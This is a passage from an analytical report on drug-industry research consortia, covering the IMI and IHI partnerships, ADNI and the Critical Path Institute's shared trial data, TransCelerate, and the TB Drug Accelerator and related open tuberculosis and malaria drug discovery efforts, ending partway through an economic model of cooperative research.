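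The evaluators relied on IMI's own records and on interviews with 20 people, 18 of whom ran the programme, were partners in it or received funding from it. These 18 know the most about the projects, but they also have reasons to want the programme to continue.

### The charge that companies set the agenda

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, published its report with Global Health Advocates while the EU was planning IMI's successor. The two groups argued that the public paid for much of the research while companies chose the subjects and took most of the benefit.

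Their best evidence came from EFPIA, the trade association, which had written that IMI could save companies a great deal because "the IMI projects replicate work that individual companies would have had to do anyway". This gave companies a good reason to join, but it was a poor argument for public money. If each company would have done the work alone, they could have shared the cost among themselves, and the subsidy partly paid for research that would have happened anyway. But EFPIA was describing only some projects, and GSK said another was "definitely not" possible without IMI.

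The campaigners also searched IMI's project descriptions for 25 research areas that the World Health Organization had named as priorities in 2013. They found nothing on hearing loss, severe bleeding after childbirth or newborn health. The only result for malaria was a mobile app for reporting side effects. They concluded that IMI had favoured the more profitable diseases on the list.

The European Commission's evaluation, however, uses 12 priority areas instead of 25 and reports that IMI's second phase covered 11 of them, with 80 projects and €2.2 billion. Both counts may be accurate, because a broad category such as infectious disease can look well covered even if nobody is studying malaria.

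Profit does not explain the gaps very well. The campaigners' search also found no projects on ischaemic heart disease, a large market for drug companies. Research on infections accounted for 36 per cent of the second phase's project costs, including work on Ebola and antibiotic-resistant bacteria, where companies struggle to make money. IMI also funded research on tuberculosis. Companies seem to have preferred problems they could not solve alone, which sometimes included unprofitable diseases but left out many others.

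The year before, IMI's managers Laverty and Meulien had defended how it chose subjects. They wrote that its research agenda followed the World Health Organization's priorities, and that companies then picked shared problems they could solve faster together. This explains why companies were willing to contribute. But the World Health Organization itself had noted in 2013 that agendas led by the drug industry, including IMI's, had not yet addressed neglected tropical diseases. A public funder that wants research on diseases companies avoid will probably have to choose some of the subjects itself.

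### The Innovative Health Initiative

IHI began in November 2021. Its private partners include associations for medical devices, medical imaging and biotechnology as well as EFPIA. The European Commission and the industry associations each hold half the votes on its board. If they cannot reach a consensus, a decision needs at least 75 per cent of the votes, so neither side can act alone.

Some of the changes addressed earlier criticisms. Anyone can now suggest a research topic through a website, and an advisory panel includes patients and health professionals. If a project runs a clinical study, the participants must try to make any resulting product available to the public on fair and reasonable terms, and must report on their efforts for four years after the project ends. This condition will not affect most precompetitive projects, which produce tools and data instead of products.

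Other changes may make it harder to take part. Private partners must cover at least 45 per cent of total project costs across the programme. IHI wants more calls in which companies and public partners apply together, but applicants to these calls have about three months to find companies willing to contribute that much. The EU also cut, from 30 to 20 per cent, the share of private contributions that can come from outside the EU and its associated countries. Some of the evaluators' interviewees thought this would encourage companies to do research in Europe, while others feared it would keep them away.

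By June 2023 IHI had selected 16 projects from its first three calls, at a total cost of about €374 million. It was too early to judge their results.

IHI can normally issue calls until the end of 2027, and its projects must finish before December 2031. Its public money comes from the EU's budget for 2021 to 2027, so a third partnership of this kind would have to be included in the EU's next research programme.

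## Shared clinical trial data and infrastructure among drug companies

Drug companies compete on how well their drugs do in clinical trials, but they share much of what they need to run them. The Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI) develops ways to measure the disease. The Critical Path Institute turns companies' old trial data into tools for planning new trials. Large drug companies also set up the non-profit TransCelerate BioPharma, which works on common forms, procedures and data.

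### Why rivals share the means of testing drugs

In the early 2000s, companies testing drugs to slow Alzheimer's disease struggled to find the right patients. Doctors diagnosed the disease from symptoms, and only a brain biopsy or an autopsy could confirm it. *Data sharing as the foundation of discovery* (Travaglia and Hoffmann, 2024) mentions a failed late-stage trial in which more than one in five patients had a different form of dementia.

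This kind of mistake greatly increases the number of patients a trial needs. Suppose a fifth of the patients do not have Alzheimer's and the drug does nothing for them. The average benefit falls to 80 per cent of what it would have been. The number of patients needed is inversely proportional to the square of the benefit the trial is designed to detect, so it rises by a factor of 1/0.8², or about 1.56. A trial that would have needed 1,000 patients now needs about 1,560.

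A company with a secret test for the disease could run cheaper trials than its rivals. But it would have to follow hundreds of people for years to develop the test, then persuade regulators to trust it based on one company's evidence.

Companies have even less reason to compete over paperwork. The same hospitals run trials for many companies, and hospital staff lose time when each company has its own forms and training requirements.

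### Measuring Alzheimer's disease

Weiner, Kanoria and colleagues (2024) recall in *Overview of Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative and future clinical trials* that companies' advisers discussed many possible measures of Alzheimer's but had no standard methods. Michael Weiner, who became ADNI's leader, and Leon Thal took a proposal to the National Institute on Aging, part of the US National Institutes of Health. The institute invited the heads of neuroscience at all the major drug companies to help plan a study.

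The Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI) started in 2004. In its first phase, about 60 clinics followed 819 people, of whom 229 were healthy, 402 had mild cognitive impairment and 188 had Alzheimer's. The clinics gave them memory tests, brain scans, and tests of blood and spinal fluid. ADNI did not test drugs, so companies could help design it without revealing anything about their own drugs.

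Different scanners can give different results for the same brain, so ADNI's scientists wrote standard procedures for taking and analysing the scans. They later added scans for amyloid and tau, two proteins that build up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's.

| Phase | Main additions |
|---|---|
| ADNI1 (from 2004) | Standard brain scans and spinal fluid tests |
| ADNI-GO | Amyloid scans, and people at an earlier stage of impairment |
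| ADNI2 | Repeated amyloid scans for everyone, and tau scans from 2015 |
| ADNI3 | Tau scans for everyone |
| ADNI4 (funded in 2022) | More blood tests, online recruitment and a more diverse group of participants |

AVID Pharmaceuticals gave ADNI2's clinics free supplies of its tracer, the substance that makes amyloid visible on a scan. This was generous, but AVID also stood to gain if amyloid scans became a standard part of drug trials.

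### Data for everyone at once

ADNI's planners decided that neither its own scientists nor the companies would see the data first. Researchers anywhere can apply for them. Travaglia and Hoffmann write that the data go to all "qualified" researchers, but ADNI's *Data Sharing and Publication Policy* (2016) says the committee reviewing applications did not think it could decide who was qualified, so it checks only where applicants work and why they want the data. Independent committees review each request for blood and spinal fluid samples because these can run out.

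Applicants for ADNI's data must describe their planned analyses, and other registered users can see these descriptions. A company may therefore reveal more about its interests by requesting the data than by nominating a protein to the SGC, which keeps companies' nominations confidential.

Accounts differ on how much intellectual property the partners gave up. *Collaboration Among Alzheimer's Researchers As A Model For Future Genetics Research* (Meyer, 2010) says they agreed that nobody would own the data or apply for patents. Travaglia and Hoffmann, who work for the foundation that managed the partnership, describe a narrower ban on claiming rights over the data in advance. Neither the 2016 policy nor ADNI's later user agreement has a clause on patents. Users may not pass on participants' records, but these documents do not stop a company from patenting something it develops with the data.

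Companies have used work from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI) to develop products. Its analyses helped Roche and Fujirebio get US Food and Drug Administration approval for spinal fluid tests they sell. Evidence that a measure works is thus precompetitive in ADNI, even though the companies that sell the tests compete with one another.

### How much ADNI helped

Companies can now use scans or spinal fluid tests to check that patients have amyloid before admitting them to a trial, and scans to see whether a drug removes it. Weiner and colleagues say that Biogen, Eisai, Lilly, Merck, Genentech and Roche all used ADNI's data to design trials. The drugs included lecanemab and donanemab, which modestly slow the disease and have FDA approval. Four others, solanezumab, verubecestat, crenezumab and gantenerumab, never became treatments. Better measures can help a company decide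 whether to continue developing a drug, though they cannot make the drug work.

It is hard to verify Travaglia and Hoffmann's claim that none of the recently approved drugs would have been possible without the open collaboration ADNI fostered. Scientists outside ADNI developed the first widely used amyloid tracer, and companies would have had good reasons to use it even without ADNI. ADNI more clearly helped by showing how different scans and fluid tests compare over many years, which no single trial was likely to do.

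By 2024, 47,735 users had requested ADNI data, and researchers had published more than 6,000 papers using them, about one for every eight users. ADNI's own investigators wrote only about a tenth of the papers. These counts are a rough measure of use, since some people who request data never analyse them, while a company may use them to plan a trial without publishing anything.

In ADNI's first phase, 90 per cent of participants were non-Latino white people, and the study excluded people with other conditions that affect thinking. The exclusions made changes due to Alzheimer's easier to measure, but a company that relies on the data may misjudge how quickly a more varied group of patients will decline. ADNI4 aims to recruit 50 to 60 per cent of its new participants from under-represented groups.

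### Companies stop paying for ADNI

The Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI) received $145 million of public money and $65 million from more than 160 companies, charities and individual donors, according to Travaglia and Hoffmann. The private money went through a charity, the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health. Contributing companies had seats on a scientific board, where they could suggest changes and pay for extra projects, but they did not get the data earlier than others.

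In 2016, FNIH expected $40 million from the National Institute on Aging for ADNI3 and was seeking another $20 million from private donors. The government then paid the full $145 million cost of ADNI4. That amount matches Travaglia and Hoffmann's total for all public money, so their total probably covers only the earlier phases.

*Biological Versus Technical Reliability of Epigenetic Clocks and Implications for Disease Prognosis*, from July 2026, still lists companies only as past contributors to ADNI in its funding statement. Companies can continue to advise ADNI through the board, which the Alzheimer's Association now manages. Since the data are open to everyone, they have little reason to resume paying while the government covers the cost. But ADNI now relies on a single public funder, as Natcast did before it closed.

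### Simulating a trial before running it

ADNI collects new data from volunteers, while the Critical Path Institute collects data that companies already have. The institute, a non-profit in Arizona, acts as a neutral third party for companies, regulators, universities and patient groups. *Critical Path for Alzheimer's Disease (CPAD) Consortium* (Sivakumaran, Priest and colleagues, 2025) describes how the institute's Alzheimer's consortium puts records from different companies' trials into a common format and uses them to model how the disease progresses. Records from control groups are especially useful because they show how patients decline without a new drug.

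The models form the basis of a trial simulator. Suppose a company expects its drug to slow decline by a quarter. It can create 800 virtual patients who decline at rates seen in past control groups, and give half of them the expected benefit. It then simulates this 18-month trial 1,000 times. If the benefit shows up clearly in only 600 runs, the real trial would have a 40 per cent chance of missing a drug that works. The company can then simulate a larger or longer trial before paying for a real one.

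The company has to supply the drug's expected benefit, so the simulator cannot predict whether the drug will work, but it can reduce the number of trials that fail because of their design. *Effective Data Sharing as a Conduit for Advancing Medical Product Development* reports a 99.6 per cent failure rate for Alzheimer's drugs between 2002 and 2012, and notes that it is often unclear afterwards what effect a drug had.

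Researchers have used pooled data in a similar way for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal nerve disease that progresses at very different speeds in different patients. A charity's database has 10,723 patient records from 23 trials. Models based on these records help companies find patients likely to decline quickly, so a smaller trial can show whether a drug slows the disease.

### Why a regulator's acceptance matters

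Regulators have accepted the Critical Path Institute's Alzheimer's simulator. American or European regulators have also endorsed the institute's tools for Parkinson's disease and Duchenne muscular dystrophy, according to *Transforming Drug Development for Neurological Disorders*.

Each company that designs a trial with its own model has to convince the regulator that the model is sound. Once a regulator has accepted a shared tool for a particular purpose, every company can use it for that purpose without having to justify it again. The regulator can still reject the trial's design or the drug.

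Regulatory acceptance also gives companies a reason to pool their data. A model based on many companies' trials is easier to defend than one based on a single company's patients, and a company loses little if its rivals use the model too. Sivakumaran and colleagues, who work at the institute and at Eisai, say the institute's record of producing tools that regulators accept encourages companies to contribute. They have an interest in saying so, but the explanation is plausible.

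Companies that contribute nothing can also benefit from an accepted tool. As with the SGC, the main advantage of taking part is influence over what the institute works on. For example, a company developing a drug for very early Alzheimer's would want the model to cover patients at that stage.

Regulatory acceptance of a model can also spread its mistakes. If the model is wrong about some group of patients, many companies may make the same mistake in designing their trials. They may also be reluctant to try a better model that regulators have not yet accepted.

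### TransCelerate

TransCelerate is closer to an industry club. Ten companies announced it in September 2012, according to RAPS's *Major Pharmaceutical Companies Join Together to Address Regulatory Challenges* (2012). They were Abbott, AstraZeneca, Boehringer Ingelheim, Bristol-Myers Squibb, Eli Lilly, GlaxoSmithKline, Johnson & Johnson, Pfizer, Roche's Genentech and Sanofi. The companies provided its money and staff.

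TransCelerate's early projects included common data standards and certification for hospitals and investigators, the doctors who run trials, according to Citeline's *Major Pharmas To Collaborate In Non-Profit Initiative To Resolve Clinical Development Hurdles*. Certification can save an investigator from repeating training for each company. TransCelerate also developed a shared online platform so that investigators could submit information once for several companies.

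Brennan (2016), in *TransCelerate Progress on Trial Efficiencies Unimpeded by Pharma Regulators*, put TransCelerate's membership at 18 companies. The consortium had 20 members in 2025 and 18 again in 2026. Companies have evidently found it worth supporting for more than a decade, but outsiders can't easily tell how much members save.

Most of the available figures on TransCelerate come from the organisation itself. By 2026 it claimed to have delivered more than 600 tools and resources and more than 700 "benefits realized". These totals do not show how large the benefits were or how many members used each tool. In TransCelerate's *Participant Data Return Webinar Presentation* (2024), the presenters declined to answer questions about which members used its tools or what the tools cost to use.

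One TransCelerate project, the Comparator Network, does have a figure for savings. It helps members buy one another's drugs, which they often need to compare with their own. MedPath's *Clinical Trial Data Sharing Initiatives Drive Innovation and Efficiency in Drug Development* reports more than $120 million in transactions and savings of 10 to 12 per cent. On $120 million, that would be roughly $12 million to $14 million, which is small for companies of this size. The estimate probably came from the members, who know what they would otherwise have paid.

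*Historical Benchmarks for Quality Tolerance Limits Parameters in Clinical Trials* describes how seven members also pooled data from 294 trials to compare warning signs that a trial was going wrong. Most measures had a similar range across trials, with a few trials far outside it. A company can use these ranges to decide when a problem in a new trial needs attention.

### Reusing past control groups

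In 2014 TransCelerate's members began exchanging data from the control groups of finished trials. Eleven companies were taking part when Alsumidaie interviewed the project's leader, Ed Bowen of Pfizer, for *TransCelerate's Placebo and SOC Data Sharing Initiative*. The companies expected to need fewer patients and to finish trials sooner. TransCelerate later reported growing use of its data platform, but that does not show that trials became smaller or faster.

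For example, a company might plan to give 200 patients its drug and 200 a placebo. If past trials can provide as much information as 100 of the placebo patients would, the company may need to recruit only 100 new patients for the placebo group, so fewer people have to accept a placebo.

Comparing new patients with past controls is risky because the two groups may differ. If ordinary care has improved since the earlier trial, patients in the new trial may do better even if the drug doesn't work. *Summarising salient information on historical controls* identifies such differences as the main concern. Past controls are safest when the trials admitted similar patients and measured the same things, which is another reason for companies to agree on common standards.

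TransCelerate has commercial competition as a source of comparison data. Medidata, which sells software for running trials, has records of more than six million people from nearly 20,000 trials, according to *The Next Horizon of Drug Development*. A company may be able to use a supplier like this instead of joining a consortium, provided the database includes comparable patients.

Specialists in vanishing white matter, a rare brain disease, have proposed a way to stop companies from using other companies' control data without sharing their own. Under the plan in *Core protocol development for phase 2/3 clinical trials*, a company receives placebo data from earlier trials only after it finishes its own trial and gives its placebo data to a separate research organisation. The first company gets nothing in return, so each has some reason to let another go first.

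### What companies still keep to themselves

TransCelerate's *Historical Trial Data Sharing* covers only control groups. Members do not have to share results from patients who took their experimental drugs, even if the drugs failed. Those results could lead a rival working on the same protein to abandon its own drug, sparing patients another failed trial. But the company that paid for the first trial would be saving its competitor a great deal of money.

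Companies made a similar distinction in eTRANSAFE, a European project on drug safety. Each set its own rules about which animal data to share, according to *The eTRANSAFE Project on Translational Safety Assessment through Integrative Knowledge Management*. They agreed that they could freely share data on untreated animals, because nobody could link the data to a particular drug. They were most protective of a drug's chemical structure, its target and the disease it was meant to treat. Some also withheld findings of harm, particularly if they were rare or related to how the drug worked. Such findings could be the most valuable warning to a competitor developing a similar drug.

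The A4 study, a trial with public funding, went further. It tested Lilly's solanezumab in people who had amyloid in their brains but no symptoms, and the drug did not slow their decline. *Advancing Open Science in Alzheimer's Disease Clinical Trials* describes how the investigators released the full trial data to other researchers in 2024. Companies can therefore share data on a failed drug, but they may be more willing if a public funder makes sharing part of the plan before anyone knows the result.

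## Open drug discovery for tuberculosis and neglected diseases

Drug companies share more of their work when they expect to earn little from it. In the TB Drug Accelerator (TBDA), a consortium that the Gates Foundation organises, rival companies show one another compounds that might become tuberculosis drugs, and one company's chemists may work on another's compound. Other projects go further and publish their work for anyone to use.

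About 1.13 million people died of tuberculosis (TB) in 2025, according to World Health Organization (WHO) figures in allAfrica's *Rwanda*. Few companies have developed drugs for the disease because it is rare in rich countries, according to *From Patient to Molecule* (2019). The newest drug in the standard four-drug treatment dates from 1968. TB and malaria are often grouped with the neglected diseases, which mainly affect poor people and attract little commercial research.

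### Why small markets widen sharing

Suppose showing a compound to rivals saves a company $5 million in research, but adds 10 percentage points to the chance that one of them will beat it to market. If the drug would earn $2 billion, the expected loss is $200 million, and the company should keep the compound secret. If it would earn $20 million, the expected loss is only $2 million, and the company gains by sharing. The precompetitive boundary can therefore lie much closer to a finished drug for TB than for cancer.

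Small sales also give companies little reason to do the research. A company that expects to earn $20 million will not spend $100 million on trials, however much its rivals share. Somebody else has to pay, and in TB research the Gates Foundation and governments have provided most of the money.

Companies still have some reasons for secrecy. A compound that kills TB bacteria may also work against a more profitable infection, or the company may have promised it to another partner.

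### How the accelerator works

The Gates Foundation launched the TB Drug Accelerator in 2010 or 2012, depending on the account. Its founding companies were Abbott, AstraZeneca, Bayer, Eli Lilly, GSK, Merck & Co and Sanofi. They joined four research institutions and agreed to develop the best prospects together, whichever company each prospect came from, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Pharma cos join research institutions to speed up discovery*.

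By 2017 there were 17 members, including eight companies, five universities and TB Alliance, a non-profit that develops TB drugs. Harvard Public Health later put the total at 26, in eight countries. Some companies have also left. AstraZeneca, Bayer, Lilly and Sanofi are missing from a later list of members in Scrip, so low sales do not guarantee that a company will stay.

Members sign an agreement on cooperation and data sharing. A company then opens part of its compound collection, and an academic laboratory tests the compounds on TB bacteria. If any work, chemists from companies or universities try to make them stronger and safer. Berthel (2017) reported in *Tuberculosis Drug Accelerator* that members had found more than 200 promising families of compounds, but had only about 30 projects looking for a good lead compound and about 10 improving one. Three compounds had become candidates for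 human trials.

Members see one another's results long before publication. They meet twice a year, work in joint teams, and disclose test results and chemical structures within the consortium. Tanya Parish, a member quoted by the Liverpool School of Tropical Medicine, said this included data that "would traditionally remain within individual organisations". A management team oversees all the projects, so it can stop groups from duplicating work.

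Much of this information never reaches the public. *Integrating chemical, genetic, and feasibility assessments for anti-tubercular target validation* (Schnappinger, Berthel and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions of a database that ranks the proteins a TB drug might target. The members' version includes companies' private data, and the public version uses the same ranking method without those data. The SGC gives its patent-free probes to everyone but stops well before there is a drug, whereas TBDA members continue to drug candidates but share the details mainly with one another.

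A company that shares a compound can still own it, although members commit to making any resulting drug available worldwide. If the owner does not want to pay for trials, it can license the compound to someone who will. Even in this unusually open field, companies use an exclusive licence when a project becomes expensive. For example, Merck & Co, known as MSD outside North America, gave the Gates Medical Research Institute, a non-profit drug developer set up by the Gates Foundation, an exclusive global licence to study two candidates. The Access to Medicine Foundation's *MSD shares high-value intellectual property assets to accelerate drug development for tuberculosis* says the institute wanted to test them for new, affordable drug combinations.

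The foundation also pays for some of the shared services. In 2022 it gave $2.5 million to Collaborative Drug Discovery (2022), the software company that runs the members' secure data vault. Companies contribute compounds, laboratory work and chemists' time.

### Sharing old antibiotics

*Identification of β-Lactams Active against Mycobacterium tuberculosis* (Gold, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the most detailed account of how members share compounds. GSK, Sanofi, Lilly and Merck supplied about 8,900 beta-lactams, the family of antibiotics that includes penicillin. The companies had made most of them decades earlier to treat other infections. Scientists had long assumed that beta-lactams did not work against TB, so almost nobody had tested these compounds against it.

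At first, only a compound's owner knew its structure. Three laboratories, at a university, a non-profit institute and a US government agency, tested the compounds blind. About 18 per cent stopped most of the bacteria from growing, compared with the usual 1 per cent or less when scientists test a company's collection against TB.

The partners chose 1,968 compounds for further tests, and had to decide which structures to reveal. They did this in four steps:

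1. Each company registered its compounds in the data vault by number, without their structures.
2. Scientists added the test results, and each company checked its own compounds for errors and for conflicts with other projects or contracts.
3. The companies sent the structures in password-protected files to Weill Cornell Medicine, which had done much of the testing, and to the vault's managers.
4. Each company confirmed in writing which structures and results the other partners could see.

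The vault's managers acted as a trusted intermediary, and a company could withhold a structure until it knew whether sharing it was worthwhile. The companies eventually revealed 638 of the 1,968 structures, about a third. They left out some because the compounds were weak or impure, so this figure does not show how many the companies wanted to keep secret.

Once everyone could see the structures, the partners chose compounds by consensus. In borderline cases, the company that had supplied the compound decided. Gold and colleagues report no serious conflicts, but they thought a smaller team would be better for the later stages, when many decision-makers could slow the work.

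The four collections overlapped very little. Only one of the active compounds whose structures the companies shared was in all four, so each company added something new. This is good evidence that pooling gives researchers more to work with, but weaker evidence that companies will share valuable secrets, because these were old compounds that nobody was developing.

The best compound reduced the bacteria in the lungs of infected mice to about an eighth of the level in untreated mice. But the mice absorbed it poorly by mouth, a serious drawback for a disease treated with months of pills. The compound was a starting point for more chemistry, which still needed funding.

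### Twelve candidates, but no approved drug yet

By March 2024 the consortium had produced 12 candidates for human trials, of which seven were still active in stages up to phase II (Duncan 2024, *The TB Drug Accelerator*). The table, based mostly on McKenna (2025), *2025 Tuberculosis Treatment Pipeline Report*, shows the progress of six drugs that members have taken into trials.

| Drug | Developer | Latest known stage |
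|---|---|---|
| TBA-7371 | TB Alliance | Phase II, August 2025 |
| TBI-223 | TB Alliance and a Chinese institute | Phase II, August 2025 |
| TBAJ-587 | TB Alliance and a European project | Phase I, August 2025 |
| TBD09 | Gates Medical Research Institute and Merck & Co | Phase II, April 2026 |
| TBD11 | Gates Medical Research Institute | Phase I, from December 2024 |
| GSK-286 | GSK | Dropped after side effects in phase I |

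TBD09 has advanced fastest in the past year. Gates Medical Research Institute's trial, *Bactericidal Activity of TBD09 in Combination With Other Drugs in Pulmonary Tuberculosis*, is registered with a start date of 10 April 2026 and a target of 150 patients.

Twelve candidates is a large number for a disease that companies had largely ignored. But in 2017 members aimed to show by 2024 that a three-drug combination could work in one month. They did not, and now aim for less than two months. None of the six drugs had reached phase III, the large trials that normally come before approval, and many drugs that enter phase II fail.

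### Testing drugs that belong to different companies

TB bacteria easily become resistant to a single drug, so patients take several at once. The drugs in the best combination will probably come from different owners. With ten new drugs there are 210 possible combinations of four, far too many to test in patients. If companies develop their drugs separately, they may not learn until years later how well the drugs work together.

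The PAN-TB collaboration tries to solve this problem. Its founders, including GSK, Johnson & Johnson's Janssen, Otsuka and Evotec, signed a joint development agreement, according to Scrip's *Pharma, Non-Profits Ally To Advance TB Drug Combinations*. TB Alliance later joined, and the Gates Foundation provides grants. The partners compare drug combinations in mice before choosing which to test in people. C-Path's *TB Platform for the Project to Accelerate New Treatments for Tuberculosis (PAN-TB)* says that qualified researchers can use the mouse data, and that clinical trial data should follow.

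This goes beyond sharing tools or compounds. Each company wants its own drug in the final combination, but the partners must be willing to drop a drug even if its owner has spent years on it.

The first PAN-TB trial tested two drug combinations. Both contained Otsuka's quabodepistat, Janssen's bedaquiline, and sutezolid, which Pfizer had abandoned. One added TB Alliance's pretomanid and the other Otsuka's delamanid. The investigators hoped to cure patients in three months or less instead of six, but stopped the trial after enrolling 93 of a planned 514 people. The table shows how many patients no longer had TB bacteria growing in samples of their sputum, the mucus they coughed up.

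| Treatment | Clear after two months | Still clear at the end of treatment |
|---|---|---|
| New combination with pretomanid | 5 of 18 (28%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |
| New combination with delamanid | 5 of 16 (31%) | 10 of 14 (71%) |
| Standard treatment | 6 of 17 (35%) | 7 of 11 (64%) |

These groups are too small to show which treatment was best. But a combination that could cure people in half the time should have cleared the bacteria faster than the standard treatment, and neither combination did. The patients were also sicker than usual, with almost 60 per cent having high levels of bacteria in their sputum. The investigators found no safety problems, and PAN-TB is choosing new combinations to test.

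The European trial PARADIGM4TB has had better results. In November 2026 its investigators reported that no patient who took one four-drug combination had detectable bacteria after 12 weeks, according to *Tuberkulose-Wirkstoff BTZ-043*. The drugs were bedaquiline, delamanid, the older antibiotic moxifloxacin, and BTZ-043, which scientists at a German research institute discovered in 2006. The investigators have chosen this combination for the next stage of testing.

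Clearing the bacteria does not always produce a lasting cure. In a separate Otsuka trial, a four-month combination did as well as the standard regimen by the end of treatment. Six months later, 82 to 88 per cent of patients on the combination had a good outcome, compared with 95 per cent on the standard regimen.

PAN-TB and PARADIGM4TB both tested drugs from several owners. Cooperation made those tests easier to arrange but could not make a weak drug combination effective.

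### Giving compounds and data to anyone

In 2010 GSK published the structures of thousands of compounds from its collection that killed malaria parasites in the laboratory. Any scientist could work on them without joining a consortium. GSK gave up little, because malaria drugs bring in little revenue and most of the compounds would never have become medicines.

A structure published online is of limited use to a biologist who cannot make the compound, so Medicines for Malaria Venture, a non-profit drug developer, sent laboratories free samples of compounds active against malaria, in a set called the Malaria Box. It later assembled the Pathogen Box, which covered TB and several other neglected diseases. In return for the samples, it asked scientists to publish their results. Many laboratories could then test the same compounds in different ways, and each new result made the earlier ones more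 useful.

The boxes supplied starting points, and other groups had to do the slower work of turning them into drugs. One such group is MalDA, a malaria consortium similar to the TBDA. *MalDA, Accelerating Malaria Drug Discovery* (2021) reports that the consortium's members were investigating how more than 200 compounds worked, some of them from Medicines for Malaria Venture, and had identified at least 23 proteins in the parasite that a drug might target.

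Open Source Malaria went further by making the research process public. Its chemists, led from the University of Sydney, posted their experiments online as they did them, including the failures, and anyone could suggest what to make next. *Efficient Synthesis and Anti-Tubercular Activity of a Series of Spirocycles* (2014) applied the same approach to TB. It described a three-step way to make a promising group of compounds, put the laboratory notebook and raw data online, and invited others to continue the work. This approach makes research easy to check and repeat, but nobody is obliged to continue it.

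India's Open Source Drug Discovery project was the most ambitious attempt to recruit volunteers. The country's Council of Scientific and Industrial Research launched it in 2008 with public money, and students and scientists collaborated online on TB research. *Open Drug Discovery Teams* (2012) judged that it had "no real international traction yet". The project later faded.

The cost of the later work is probably part of the reason. Volunteers can study genes or suggest molecules on a computer, but somebody has to pay chemists to make the molecules and laboratories to test them in animals. Trials in people cost far more, and companies are unlikely to pay for them without exclusive rights. An open project therefore needs a government or charity that will keep paying for many years.

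### Drugs developed through licences

The non-profit developers with the clearest successes use licences and contracts. TB Alliance's pretomanid is part of six-month treatments that the WHO recommended in late 2022 for almost everyone with drug-resistant TB. Many of these patients previously needed treatment for nine months or longer. TB Alliance (2026) puts the number of six-month treatments at about 175,000 a year.

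The Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative, another non-profit, also works through contracts with companies. It developed fexinidazole, a pill for sleeping sickness, with Sanofi. Sanofi contributed its experience in manufacturing and dealing with regulators, which a project does not gain by publishing data.

Sutezolid shows how a licence can help to revive an abandoned drug. Its development stalled after Pfizer dropped it. Scrip's *New Patent Pool Deal For TB Drug Abandoned By Pfizer* reports that the Medicines Patent Pool, which negotiates licences for medicines that poorer countries need, reached an agreement with Johns Hopkins University to restart it. In March 2017 the pool gave TB Alliance a non-exclusive licence to patents on using sutezolid with other drugs. According to Medicines Patent Pool (2020), both organisations wanted knowledge about the drug to be a global public good. The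 patents did not stop them from sharing that knowledge, and other developers could also seek a licence because TB Alliance's was non-exclusive.

TB Alliance also has one of the most advanced new drugs, sorfequiline, which it has developed since the earliest stages of research. Its *Phase 2 Clinical Trial Results Show Potential to Shorten TB Treatment Time* (2025) reports that a combination containing sorfequiline was more active than the standard treatment. TB Alliance planned to start a phase III trial in 2026. These are the developer's own claims, and greater activity in phase II may not lead to more cures.

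Openness explains only part of the progress against TB. Regulators approved bedaquiline in 2012 and delamanid in 2014, too soon for the TBDA to have contributed much to either. Companies had discovered both through conventional tests of compounds on bacteria. Approval of pretomanid followed in 2019. None of the TBDA's own candidates has been approved, but they have had less time, so this does not show that sharing failed.

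It is also hard to separate the effect of sharing from that of the other advantages the TBDA's members had, which included foundation money, experienced industrial chemists and a team to choose among projects. India's project was more open but had fewer of these advantages, and it achieved less. TB Alliance relies on licences and has the same advantages, but it belongs to the TBDA, so it is not an independent comparison. The evidence suggests that sharing helps well-funded teams waste less work and find more starting points, but cannot replace the money and skill needed to develop them.

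### Depending on a few donors

The Gates Foundation organises the TBDA, funds PAN-TB and supports the institute that is testing TBD09 and TBD11. It also pays for smaller projects. In September 2026, for example, AN2 Therapeutics announced that the foundation had extended its funding for TB research with GSK. A single donor can coordinate work that would otherwise be scattered, but its opinions about which drugs are promising influence most of the field. If the donor stopped funding this work, companies would have little commercial reason to take over.

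Large trials depend more on governments, especially the US government, the biggest funder of TB research. In 2025 it cancelled or suspended many research grants and restricted payments to foreign partners. WHO (2025) cites a report that possible cuts at the US National Institutes of Health put at least 20 TB trials in South Africa at risk.

Trials in children were among those affected. Investigators paused a study of pretomanid in May 2025, after enrolling 27 children. Investigators in a delamanid study followed children for 30 weeks instead of the planned 90, so they will know less about the drug's long-term safety. Another trial, funded by the US aid agency, resumed after a short interruption. McKenna says children already wait 8 to 13 years longer than adults for new TB medicines.

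These cuts threaten clinical trials, whereas the TBDA was set up to improve the earlier search for drugs. Its members can keep finding compounds with the foundation's money, but they will need hospitals and trained staff to test them. In June 2026, South African and American researchers published a successful trial of a six-month treatment for drug-resistant TB that is also suitable for young children and pregnant women. allAfrica's *South Africa* warns that such trials may become rare, because the US government has sharply cut the budget of the institution that paid for this one.

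## Whether consortia increase their members' innovation

The history of a single consortium, such as the TB Drug Accelerator, rarely shows how much the sharing itself helped. Economists have tried to isolate the effect of membership by comparing members with similar firms that stayed out, mainly using data on SEMATECH and on government-sponsored consortia in Japan. SEMATECH's members probably spent less on research than they would have otherwise, but that may only be because they stopped duplicating one another's work. Members of the Japanese consortia took out slightly more patents than comparable firms.

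### When firms that plan together do more research

In 1988 the economists Claude d'Aspremont and Alexis Jacquemin published an influential model of what happens when two competitors plan their research together. The firms make the same product. Each can do research to lower its costs, and some of the benefit goes to the other firm.

The price is P = a − bQ, where Q is the total amount the two firms sell. Firm i's cost of making one unit is A − xᵢ − βxⱼ, where xᵢ is how much the firm's own research lowers its cost and xⱼ is how much its rival's research lowers the rival's cost. The spillover, β, is the share of xⱼ that firm i also gets, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). A firm must spend γx²/2 on research to lower its own cost by x, so each further reduction costs more than the last.

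The firms choose their research first and then compete for sales. If each decides how much to sell while taking the other's sales as given, firm i sells

qᵢ = [(a − A) + (2 − β)xᵢ + (2β − 1)xⱼ] / 3b

and earns bqᵢ² before paying for its research. The term with xⱼ shows how a rival's research affects firm i. The research lowers the rival's own cost by the full amount but firm i's cost by only β of it. If β is below one half, the rival gains so much more that firm i loses sales. If β is above one half, firm i sells more as well.

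A firm choosing alone ignores this effect on its rival. It does more research until the next improvement would cost as much as it earned, which happens when γxᵢ = 2(2 − β)qᵢ/3. The firms are identical, so they do the same amount of research. Substituting the expression for qᵢ gives

x (alone) = (a − A)(2 − β) / [4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β)]

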